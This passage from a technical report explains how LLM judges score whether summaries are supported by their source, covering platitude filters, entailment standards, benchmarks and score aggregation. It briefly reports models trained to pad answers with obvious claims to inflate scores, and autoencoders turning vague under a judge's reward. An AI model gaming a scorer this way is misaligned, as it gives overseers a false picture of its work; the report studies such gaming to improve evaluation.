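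This recall counts statements without weighing their importance. Five verifiable, supported statements such as "The clinic has a refrigerator" and "The clinic had doses of vaccine" would earn a perfect 1.0. Song and colleagues also note that the score favors longer answers, which is a disadvantage when a short one would do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the method as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

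### Counting only claims that add something

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, deal with claims that are checkable but obvious. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human", repeated ten times, would get a perfect score from a method that counts supported claims. Their filter goes between the step that lists the claims and the step that checks them:

1. Someone writes a short list of statements that are true of almost any subject in the field. For biographies, these include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A model can also write the list.
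2. A model estimates how likely each claim is, given those statements. The less likely the claim, the more informative it is.
3. A program selects the set of claims with the most total information, under the condition that no selected claim entails another. This removes repetitions. Most of the selected claims must also follow from the original text, so that the filter doesn't favor surprising claims that the splitting step invented.
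4. The judge checks only the selected claims, and the score is the share that pass.

The measure of information is the negative logarithm of the claim's probability:

> information = −log(probability of the claim, given the obvious statements)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99 percent likely has an information value of about 0.01, while one that is 5 percent likely has a value of about 3. Jiang and colleagues also drop claims that follow directly from the obvious statements. For the clinic notice, the obvious statements might include "vaccines need careful storage", in which case the filter would remove claim 5 and leave the other four.

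To test the filter, they trained language models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They then scored these texts with FActScore, the fact-by-fact method mentioned earlier. They did the same for medical answers, using SAFE. The results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, were:

| Text | Biographies | Biographies with CORE | Medical answers | Medical answers with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
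| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |

Without the filter, the least informative biographies scored 29 points higher than the ordinary ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2 percent by writing uninformative biographies. With the filter, its score fell to 0.7 percent.

Padding could also hide errors. In some biographies, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims with false ones and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean originals, but they never did when the filter was used.

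These tests show that the filter penalizes deliberately empty writing, but they include no human ratings of how informative each text was. The 12-point drop for ordinary medical answers is a concern. The answers may have contained many obvious truths, or the filter may have removed correct statements that patients need. For example, "See a doctor if the pain gets worse" is predictable, but leaving it out could be dangerous.

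For most summaries, a developer can start with a simpler method than CORE. The judge labels platitudes, a program leaves them out of the score, and a second pass merges repeated claims. The developer then reports how many claims remain. CORE is worth the extra work when a model might learn to exploit the score.

### Broad claims about a model's internal state

AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides a harder case. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for putting these numbers into words. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both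 models for an accurate reconstruction.

A judge can't check a description of an activation against a known correct meaning, but it can check any claims the description contains about the text the model was reading. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, rate how specific each one was, and compare it with the text.

Claims about themes were supported more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, one thematic claim was that it was about records of the Joseon dynasty. More specific claims named a historical figure or gave an alleged quotation. One false claim was that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals.

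A pass on a broad claim is weaker evidence that the method can read activations than a pass on a specific one, because a guess is more likely to be right. Suppose that one text in five is about history and one in a thousand is about the Joseon dynasty. A method that read activations perfectly would pass on "history" only five times as often as a model that always guessed it, but could pass on "Joseon dynasty" up to a thousand times as often. Correct guesses would also make themes pass more often than details, even if the method were no better at reading themes.

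Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still recommend reading the descriptions for themes. A person using a description wants to know which parts are likely to be true, and themes are more likely to be true than specific details. Most false details were related to the text, so the theme was often right even when the detail was wrong. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were also more likely to be true, and the researchers trust a specific claim more if it recurs.

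The researchers also use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The mention of Russian was useful because it was specific enough to point to a cause, unlike a true platitude such as "the model is processing a conversation".

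This advice has limits because the Haiku judge sometimes misclassified claims and the results cover only claims about the input text. The results don't show that broad claims about what the model is thinking are more reliable than specific ones.

### Measuring whether a description is specific

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure specificity separately from support. They give a judge a description and a question about the original text, but not the text. They then replace the description with one written for a closely related text that has a different answer. For example, one text might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other "Bob lent Alice a book". The score compares how much probability the judge gives the correct answer in each case:

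> separation = log(probability with the right description / probability with the other description)

A platitude adds nothing to the score because it fits both texts. If the only detail in both descriptions is that someone lent a book, the judge's answer should stay the same whichever one it reads, and the score is 0. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the right description and 0.3 with the other, the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1.

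Descriptions can become more specific while a smaller share of their claims is supported. As Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, but so did the share of unsupported or contradicted claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found that false claims stayed roughly constant. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet the judge could answer most questions about the text from the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a description with false claims can still identify the right text if its true claims are the ones that distinguish that text from others.

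A developer could adapt this test for summaries by checking each claim against a second source on the same subject, such as another clinic's notice about a broken refrigerator. "Safe vaccine storage is important" would fit both notices, while "Staff discarded all 120 doses" would probably fit only one. The second source has to cover the same subject because even a vague claim about vaccines would seem specific when checked against a football report.

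The risk of platitudes is greatest when a model is trained on a judge's score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions eventually became "vague and hedgy". This is expected, because a vague claim avoids the penalty.

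They solved the problem by using the judge for only 50 rounds, after 500 rounds without it. The claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss on their other tests was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had planted in the activations. A developer who trains a model with a consistency judge should therefore track how specific the model's outputs are, and stop or change the reward if the score rises while the outputs become vaguer.

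## Judging plausible inferences that the source does not state

Excluding the platitude, the clinic summary has four claims. Its support score is 3/4 if the grader accepts claim 4, "The heat had spoiled the doses," and 2/4 if the grader rejects it.

### How strongly the source suggests a claim

Inferences differ in how easily they could be false while the source is true:

| Strength | Example | How it could still be false |
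|---|---|---|
| Strictly entailed | The refrigerator failed in March. | It couldn't be. |
| Any reader would conclude it | Staff discarded the doses. | A waste contractor discarded them. |
| Likely | The heat had spoiled the doses. | The doses still worked, and staff discarded them as a precaution. |
| Merely possible | A power cut caused the failure. | The motor burned out. |

A grader that passes only strict entailments gives the clinic summary 1/4, because claim 2 names the staff and the notice doesn't. The score rises to 2/4 if the grader also passes what any reader would conclude, and to 3/4 if it passes likely inferences too. Passing every claim that could be true given the notice also gives 3/4 here, but this is the same as the contradiction standard.

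The strength of an inference depends on what the reader knows. Most refrigerated vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8°C, so a nurse may find claim 4 obvious. A pharmacist who knows that some vaccines survive a night at 14°C may be less sure.

Small changes in wording also matter. "Staff discarded the doses because the refrigerator had become too warm" is a safer claim than claim 4, "The heat had spoiled the doses", because it is true even if the staff were only being careful. It gives the staff's reason, while claim 4 describes the condition of the vaccines, which is not in the notice. A judge that treats the two sentences as paraphrases will pass claim 4 too easily.

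### The dispute over entailment

So far, this report has counted a claim as supported if the source states or entails it. Researchers have disagreed for twenty years about what entailment should mean in this kind of task. In 2005, the organizers of the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a competition for programs that judge pairs of texts, defined it loosely. They said that one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. By that definition, the source could well entail claim 4.

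Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected the same year, in *Local Textual Inference*. They wanted to distinguish what the meaning of a sentence guarantees, what a speaker only suggests, and what readers add from general knowledge. Christopher Manning replied in 2006, in a paper with the same main title, that useful systems need the inferences ordinary readers make, and that people can recognize these without training in semantics. The three answered in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* that they wanted to distinguish kinds of inference without excluding any.

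That last position suits a grader best, and the instructions given earlier apply it by having the judge mark claim 4 as an inference. If the judge can only choose "supported" or "unsupported", it has to settle the dispute itself and may do so differently each time.

Manning's view works only if ordinary readers agree. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested this in 2019, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, by collecting 50 ratings for each of about 500 sentence pairs. Many disagreements remained when they collected more ratings or showed people more context. For some pairs the ratings fell into separate groups, so the average described nobody's opinion and there was no "typical reader".

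One response is to ask people how likely a claim is instead of asking them to label it. Tongfei Chen and colleagues did this in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2020) for part of the caption collection that Bowman and colleagues had built. Pairs with the same label often received quite different probabilities. This would help with the clinic summary, where the spoiled doses and the power cut are both "unmentioned" but the spoiled doses are much more likely. But an average of 0.5 can mean that every reader is unsure, or that half are certain the claim is true and half are certain it is false, and a developer would want to handle those cases differently.

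### Labels for borderline additions

Most benchmarks force borderline claims into "consistent" or "inconsistent". When Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* in 2024, they gave these claims labels of their own:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Questionable | People would disagree about whether it is a hallucination. |
| Benign | It is clearly a hallucination, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept it. |
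| Unwanted | It contradicts the source, or it is an addition that is neither inferable nor true. |

Claim 3, which gives the wrong date, is unwanted. Claim 4 could be benign or questionable, and choosing between those labels means guessing how other people would react.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect parts of each summary. The worst label an annotator gave in a summary counted as that annotator's verdict on it. Agreement, where 0 is again chance, was 0.748 for the clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. These scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

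The treatment of borderline claims affects which model looks best. These are the shares of summaries with a hallucination, for four of the ten models:

| Model | Counting only unwanted | Counting all three labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 65.6% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate in the first column and GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest in the second, but with about 60 summaries per model, they are only two or three summaries apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes more, dropping from fourth place to joint seventh, because 21 percent of its summaries contained benign additions and nothing worse. A developer who fails every unstated inference would penalize this model mostly for additions that the annotators thought a reader would accept.

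*FaithBench* is better known for its results on automatic detectors. The best, GPT-4-Turbo with a simple prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 58 percent, and most of the others scored between 50 and 57, where guessing would give 50. These figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which popular detectors disagreed, and used several of the tested detectors to make that choice. The models are also at least two years old. But the results do show that, on hard cases, these detectors predicted people's judgments only slightly better than guessing.

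### Showing the judge how people decided

If people's decisions are hard to predict from a definition, a judge may do better with examples. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested this with a method called FaithJudge. They used a version of *FaithBench* with 75 articles and ten summaries of each. For each summary it graded, the judge also received the other nine summaries of the same article, with the parts people had marked, the labels on those parts and the related passages in the article.

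With the examples, o3-mini set to reason at length reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the same model with the strict prompt from FACTS Grounding and no examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5 percent with the examples, but a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not improve with them. As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, the judge caught more of the bad summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more of the good ones.

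The improvement depends on having labelled summaries of the same article. Different models tend to make errors on the same passages, so the nine examples probably show the judge where errors are likely as well as how strict the annotators were. This is practical for a leaderboard, where people can label summaries of a fixed set of articles once and the judge can then grade every new model. It does not help a clinic that publishes a new notice each week, because labelling nine summaries of each notice takes longer than checking the one it wants to use.

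The figure of 84 percent also leaves out the borderline cases. Tamber and colleagues calculated it from the 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries, and excluded 84 benign and 67 questionable ones, a fifth of the total. Their published counts show what happened to these:

| Human label | Judge passed | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
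| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

Balanced accuracy falls to about 79 percent if every benign or questionable summary counts as inconsistent, and to about 78 percent if the benign ones count as consistent instead. The judge still does fairly well overall, but its performance on the borderline summaries alone was close to chance. When Tamber and colleagues gave it "benign" as a third option, it used that label for only 10 of the 84 benign summaries. The judge therefore learned from the examples to find clear errors, but not to recognize an acceptable inference.

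### When the inference is the product

Some systems are meant to draw inferences. Cresta, which sells software for call centers, has a tool that answers questions such as why customers chose a particular insurance plan. Customers rarely state their reasons, so a judge that accepted only explicit statements would fail most of the tool's answers.

Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, describe how they graded such claims. In one of their invented conversations, a customer mentions wanting to use a specific dentist and then asks to change the plan. The claim to check is "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." Their guideline has annotators split it up and apply a different test to each part:

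- Words with a concrete meaning, such as "plan" and "dentist", need an explicit mention.
- Descriptions such as "specific" can rest on explicit or implied evidence.
- Words for feelings, attitudes and choices can rest on implied evidence.
- The relation between the parts, here the customer's reason, needs explicit or implied evidence of its own.

The claim passes only if every part does. Testing the relation separately is the most useful step for claim 4, because the notice mentions both the doses and the high temperature. A careless judge might find both and pass the claim without checking whether the notice states that the temperature ruined the doses.

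The guideline raised agreement between two annotators from 0.28 to 0.58. Agreement then rose to 0.82, but only because Shin and colleagues removed 84 claims that people could reasonably judge either way, leaving 410. Of the removed claims, 53 concerned relations such as causes and 31 concerned feelings. The guideline therefore settled some disagreements, but about one claim in six remained arguable, close to the share of borderline summaries in *FaithBench*.

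The removed claims show which inferences are hard to judge. Annotators agreed that a customer who said "That's great news!" about a plan was satisfied with it. They disagreed about whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing insurance card was frustrated. They also disagreed about a customer who was happy with a new plan's coverage, because the customer was moving house and might have changed plans for that reason. Shin and colleagues conclude that people agree when a concrete message implies the claim, and disagree when they have to supply an assumption. Claim 4 falls between these cases, because 14°C is concrete evidence but the reader must assume that it was high enough, for long enough, to ruin the vaccines.

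OpenAI's o1 did best of the 17 models on the 410 remaining claims, with an F1 of 0.86 for finding unsupported claims. It was given a prompt based on the guideline and wrote out its reasoning. With a simple question instead, it scored 0.80. The guideline also raised GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.84, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.82 to 0.76. Shin and colleagues had adjusted the prompt only for o1.

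Their prompt is more lenient than one would expect from the scores. It requires only "minimal implicit evidence" of a feeling. In its example, a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, and the accepted inference is that the customer "must have been annoyed". That is likely, but some people complain calmly. A judge that learns from a prompt to treat likely inferences as certain will pass many claims like claim 4.

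### Three prompts, three scores

Developers who copy a published prompt also copy its rule for inferences, often without noticing. Three prompts from 2026 have different rules. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as grounded if it is a reasonable inference or combines several statements in the source, but not if it is an unsupported extrapolation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of hallucination in financial summaries, including drawing conclusions beyond the text and inventing a link between cause and effect. *FBS* (Wang, 2026), a paper about a faster design for language models, includes a prompt that passes only claims with explicit support and forbids outside knowledge.

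Nobody has run these prompts on the clinic summary, but their wording suggests the following results, with the platitude left out:

| Prompt | Claim 2 (staff discarded the doses) | Claim 4 (heat had spoiled them) | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Pass | Probably pass | 3/4 |
| Pawar and colleagues | Pass | Fail | 2/4 |
| Wang | Pass or fail | Fail | 2/4 or 1/4 |

Scores from the three prompts could range from 0.25 to 0.75, even though all three require support from the source. A developer who checked only which standard the prompts used would wrongly expect similar scores.

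The prompts served different purposes, which explains some of this. Tang and colleagues used theirs to screen artificial conversations for a test of judges. One conversation in each pair had a single planted flaw, and all the other statements in the pair had to be sound. Rejecting every statement that combined two sentences of the source would have eliminated many good conversations. The judges under test used a different prompt.

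Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY wanted to detect summaries that infer more than the source supports. They had a model write financial texts designed to lead a summarizer into such inferences. For example, some texts report two related events without any causal connection, so that a summarizer might add "because". Others give figures without interpreting them, so that it might write that they suggest strong performance. GPT-4.1 then judged each summary twice, and a summary that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

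Like these traps, the clinic notice mentions a warm refrigerator and then discarded doses, with no "because" between them. The connection is missing from the artificial texts by design, but the person who wrote the notice probably left it out because it was obvious. People often skip obvious steps, so if a real document doesn't state a cause, that is weak evidence that there was none. A strict rule that works well on trap texts may therefore raise too many false alarms on ordinary notices, letters and news reports.

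The rule varies even within finance. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, has an error category called "excessive inference" for speculative or overgeneralized conclusions that the facts don't warrant. This allows well-supported inferences, whereas the wording of Pawar and colleagues seems to exclude any conclusion that goes beyond the text.

Wang's rule is the easiest to apply consistently, because the judge can look for a matching sentence. But it may reject claims no reader would question. Under a literal reading, even claim 2 fails. The judge can answer "unclear" instead of "not supported", but the score counts only supported claims, so both answers affect it in the same way.

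Words such as "reasonable", "beyond the text" and "explicit" leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. The rule is clearer with an example of an inference to accept and one to reject. A clinic could accept "Staff discarded the doses" and reject "The heat had spoiled the doses", or accept both if it prefers a looser rule.

### What the judge already knows

Accepting claim 4 requires knowing that warmth ruins vaccines, which the notice doesn't mention. Forbidding all outside knowledge would rule out most inferences and even some ordinary reading. But a judge that uses outside knowledge freely may pass claims because they are true, whether or not they follow from the source.

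Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested whether judges can distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the source supports it. They added a short description of a name to correct news summaries. In their example, a summary mentions a hospital in Belfast, and the article doesn't describe the city. One version adds that Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom, which is true, and another adds that it is a city in America, which is false. The judge had to decide whether each summary had no addition, a true one or a false one.

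The 1,336 summaries were split about evenly among the three groups, so guessing gave an F1 of 0.32. GPT-4o reached only 0.46, and prompting it to reason step by step did not change the score. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors. In 19, the model reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the article supported the added detail. In nine others, it called a true addition false because it had too little evidence.

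Looking up evidence helped a little. In the best version, the judge checked a claim against the article, worked out what information was missing, and searched for it. This raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.50 and corrected 11 of the 19 errors. The gain is hard to interpret, though, because some of the "outside" evidence came from GPT-4o itself. Qi and colleagues had it write background facts because Wikidata, the public database they tried, often lacked a matching entry.

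Larger models weren't a reliable solution either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the version with 72 billion did no better. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt helped a small Llama model and slightly hurt GPT-4o. This suggests that FaithJudge's much larger gain comes from using examples about the same article rather than from examples in general.

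These models are from 2024, and the task is somewhat artificial, since a summary would rarely explain where Belfast is. But the main error is the same one judges made with the asteroid Ryugu, when they passed a correct name that the article didn't contain. To avoid this, the judge should first decide whether the source supports a claim, ignoring whether the claim is true, and then check the truth of only the claims that failed. If one question covers both, the judge can pass a true addition before looking for it in the source.

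The second check is worth having because true additions can be valuable. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average with four automatic methods that check each claim against outside knowledge. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, but they recovered when outside knowledge counted.

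SciNews contains summaries of scientific papers for general readers. It was the only one of the five datasets where the models' instructions invited explanations of technical terms, while the instructions for the other four forbade additions. A grader that uses only the source will penalize these explanations, even though general readers need them. The researchers argue that people mostly add background on purpose, while models more often make it up. Their results fit this explanation, but a higher average score doesn't show why a writer added something.

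Outside knowledge can't settle every inference. A vaccine storage guide can show that 14°C is too warm, but confirming that these 120 doses had spoiled would require a test of the doses or a statement from the manufacturer. A sensible rule is to let the judge use general knowledge to connect facts in the source, but to require that the source itself support any claim about what happened in the particular case.

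### Making the judge show the missing step

A judge is more likely to notice a weak inference if it has to write down what the inference assumes. A developer could add the following to the earlier instructions, although nobody has tested this wording:

> For each claim marked INFERENCE, write the general fact that a reader must assume to get from the SOURCE to the claim. Then write LIKELY if this fact usually holds and the SOURCE gives the details needed to apply it. Write POSSIBLE if the fact often fails or the SOURCE does not give those details. Do not count the claim as better supported because you know it is true.

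For claim 4, the judge should write something like "Vaccines left at 14°C overnight usually spoil" and label the claim LIKELY. For "A power cut caused the failure", it would find nothing in the notice about the electricity supply and write POSSIBLE. Claim 2 skips this step because the judge counts it as supported under the earlier instructions.

The developer can then decide how to score a claim labelled LIKELY. A patient loses nothing by believing that the heat had spoiled the doses, so a grader for patient notices can pass the claim and report 3/4. The clinic's insurer, however, may pay only for doses that were unusable. In a summary for the insurer, claim 4 should fail because the clinic did not say whether the doses were unusable.

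If the purpose isn't settled, it is better to report both scores, 2/4 without likely inferences and 3/4 with them. A large gap between them means the output relies heavily on inference, and someone should read the inferred claims before anyone acts on them.

The summary itself is often easy to fix. "Staff discarded all 120 doses after finding the refrigerator at 14°C" gives readers the same facts as the notice and lets them draw the conclusion. If the summary has to include the inference, it can say that the heat had probably spoiled the doses but that the notice doesn't confirm this. A judge should pass that sentence even under a strict rule, as long as the step that lists the claims keeps the word "probably".

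## Turning verdicts into a score between 0 and 1

The clinic summary's scores of 0.4 and 0.8 are shares of claims. A score of 0.8 from another tool could measure something quite different about the same summary, so a developer needs to know what a score measures before comparing it with others or choosing a pass mark.

### Four meanings of 0.8

Suppose a summary of a patient's record makes ten claims. Nine are right, but the tenth gives ten times the correct dose of a drug.

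| Kind of score | What 0.8 means | Score for this summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | Four claims in five pass | 0.9 |
| Probability | The whole output has an 80 percent chance of being consistent | Nearly 0 |
| Severity | Any errors are fairly minor | Nearly 0 |
| Rescaled rating | The judge chose about 4 out of 5 | Depends on the rubric |

The probability is nearly 0 because the judge has found an error, so the summary is consistent only if the judge is mistaken. If the tenth claim instead gave the wrong room number for an appointment, the share and the probability would stay the same, but the severity score would be much higher.

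If a judge gives each of the nine good claims a 0.98 probability of being supported and the claim about the dose a 0.01 probability, the average is 0.88. The product, which estimates the probability that every claim is supported, is 0.008.

The average and the product also differ when the judge finds no error. If every claim has a 0.98 chance of being correct, the average is 0.98 at any length, but the product is 0.82 for ten claims and 0.45 for forty. Multiplication assumes that errors occur independently. One misread passage often causes several errors, so the true probability that every claim is correct is usually higher than the product.

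Ratings from 1 to 5 need rescaling. The usual formula is (rating − 1)/4, which turns a 4 into 0.75. Some developers divide by 5 instead, so a 4 becomes 0.8 and the worst possible output still gets 0.2.

The meaning of a rating also depends on the rubric, and an output can fit two of the rubric's descriptions. Under the rubric by Haldar and colleagues, the overdose in the clinic summary is both "one clear factual distortion", which earns a 3, and a direct contradiction, which earns a 1, so the rescaled score could be 0.5 or 0.

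### Combining the verdicts

A developer can combine the verdicts on individual claims in different ways. The table shows the clinic summary's score under several rules, where a supported claim counts as 1, an unmentioned one as 0.5 and a contradicted one as 0. The last column shows the score with the date in claim 3 corrected.

| Rule | How it works | Summary as written | With the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
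| Mean | Average the five values | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest value | 0 | 0.50 |
| All-or-nothing | Give 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity weights | Count the date three times | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | Favor the high values | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Power mean, exponent −1 | Favor the low values | 0 | 0.71 |

The mean is best for tracking progress, because it rises with each claim the model gets right. It is a poor safety check, because enough correct claims can keep the score high despite any error.

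All-or-nothing scoring suits deciding whether to publish an output without human review. The score depends heavily on which standard is used. The corrected summary still fails under the support standard because of claims 4 and 5, but it would score 1 under the contradiction standard.

The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of sound claims, and these mistakes are independent, a perfect output with ten claims passes 82 percent of the time, but one with forty claims passes only 45 percent of the time. A developer who uses this rule on long outputs should have someone recheck the failed claims.

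The minimum is slightly more informative, because it separates an output whose worst claim is unmentioned in the source from one that contradicts the source. But it doesn't reflect how many bad claims there are.

Severity weights let important claims count for more:

> weighted score = sum of (weight × value) / sum of weights

Moderate weights don't lower the score enough when a summary contains a fatal error. If the dose in the patient summary is wrong, giving it a weight of 3 and the other nine claims a weight of 1 yields 9/12 = 0.75. The weight would have to be 81 to bring the score down to 0.1, and a longer summary would need a larger one. A simpler solution is to cap the score at 0.1 whenever the source contradicts a claim about a dose, however good the rest of the summary is. GAMUT's coverage formula is a milder way to penalize errors more than omissions, using a double penalty for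 contradictions.

Severity is different from the degree of support. Meshkov has the judge choose from five levels, worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A claim that is about half grounded in the source and half made up gets a generous 0.7. A judge might also give 0.7 to claim 3 in the clinic summary, which is right except for the date, although the date is the part a patient would act on.

### Half credit for unmentioned claims

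Giving unmentioned claims 0.5 is a compromise between the two standards, because the result is always the average of the support score and the contradiction score. For the clinic summary, that is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6.

The drawback is that two unmentioned claims lower the score as much as one contradiction. An output with ten claims scores 0.9 if its only fault is a wrong drug dose. It also scores 0.9 if its only faults are two platitudes, even though the two outputs are not equally good.

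Half credit also pulls scores towards 0.5. An unmentioned claim lowers a score above 0.5 and raises one below it, so a model can improve a bad output's score by adding unsupported details. The answer about 5G networks, whose 20 claims all got the label "idk", would score 0.5.

Half credit is easier to justify when the middle label means that the judge can't decide. If a claim is equally likely to be supported or not, its expected score is 0.5. But many tools use the same label for "the source doesn't mention this" and "I am not sure", and the judge may be certain that the source doesn't mention something. Developers should use a separate label for each.

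Another option is to leave uncertain verdicts out of the calculation. Meshkov points out that this inflates the score when many verdicts are uncertain and gives no score when all of them are.

### The power mean

The generalized power mean has an adjustable exponent, p, that controls how much the worst claims count:

> power mean = (average of each value raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. Larger exponents move the result towards the highest value, and smaller ones towards the lowest. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean takes its place. Meshkov gives results for three verdicts worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7:

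| Exponent | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.773 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.925 |

These changes are gradual because none of the verdicts is 0. If even one verdict is 0, any exponent of 0 or below makes the score 0 however many claims the output has, so one failed claim fails the whole output.

Meshkov's method hides the exponent behind a "temperature" from 0.1 (strict) to 1.0 (lenient), where 0.5 corresponds to the ordinary mean. It then multiplies the result by a penalty for claims with no support:

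> penalty = (1 − share of claims worth 0)^(1.5 − temperature)

The answer about heart attacks, which had three correct symptoms and a dangerous recommendation to see a therapist, has a plain mean of 0.75, while Meshkov thinks an expert would give it between 0.3 and 0.5. The formula gives practically 0 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.56 at 0.5, and 0.82 at 0.9. The expert's range lies between the scores at 0.3 and 0.5, but a sensible temperature is hard to choose because the score climbs from 0.04 to 0.56 as the temperature goes from 0.46 to 0.50.

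The exponent also does little to improve the ranking of outputs. If every verdict is pass or fail, the power mean with a positive exponent p is the share of passing claims raised to the power 1/p, which changes the scores but not their order. With five levels the order can change, but when Meshkov replaced the power mean with an ordinary mean, the correlation with expert ratings of news summaries fell only from 0.667 to 0.663. Four sets of values for the five levels gave correlations within 0.005 of each other.

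Most developers can therefore use the ordinary mean and add a separate rule for serious errors. A rule that a summary with a wrong dose fails is easier to explain to a clinic than an exponent of −3.5.

### When the judge names a number

Many developers skip the verdicts and ask the judge for a rating. This takes less computation, but the ratings tend to vary between runs and to bunch together.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each model rated every answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even for the most stable models, at least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that answer, and for the least stable, about half did.

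The ratings were also too high to distinguish good answers from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the larger models gave even the rejected answers an average rating between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50 percent of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in another 42 percent. Using the 1 to 10 scale reduced these ties to 27 percent.

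These judges assessed general quality and had no source to check against. A consistency judge has a more clearly defined task, so it may do better. But a developer should still have it rate some outputs several times, because a change from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale lowers the rescaled score from 0.75 to 0.5.

Turning off the randomness makes the ratings repeatable, but they can still depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested five judges with the randomness off and changed only the form of the rubric. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. These changes altered between 16 and 28 percent of GPT-4o's ratings, depending on the dataset and the change. They altered up to 46 percent of the ratings from Qwen3-8B, a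 much smaller model.

Some format changes brought the ratings closer to human ones. On one dataset, listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.567 to 0.584. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly on the same dataset but hurt Qwen3-8B. No format was best for every judge, so a developer should test a few and then keep one fixed, because scores from different formats aren't comparable.

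Li and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer with its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, several judges' ratings moved towards it. A reference with a score of 5 changed about 45 percent of GPT-4o's ratings, but generally made the judges more accurate. If a prompt includes only one scored example, it should be one with full marks.

### Bunching in the middle

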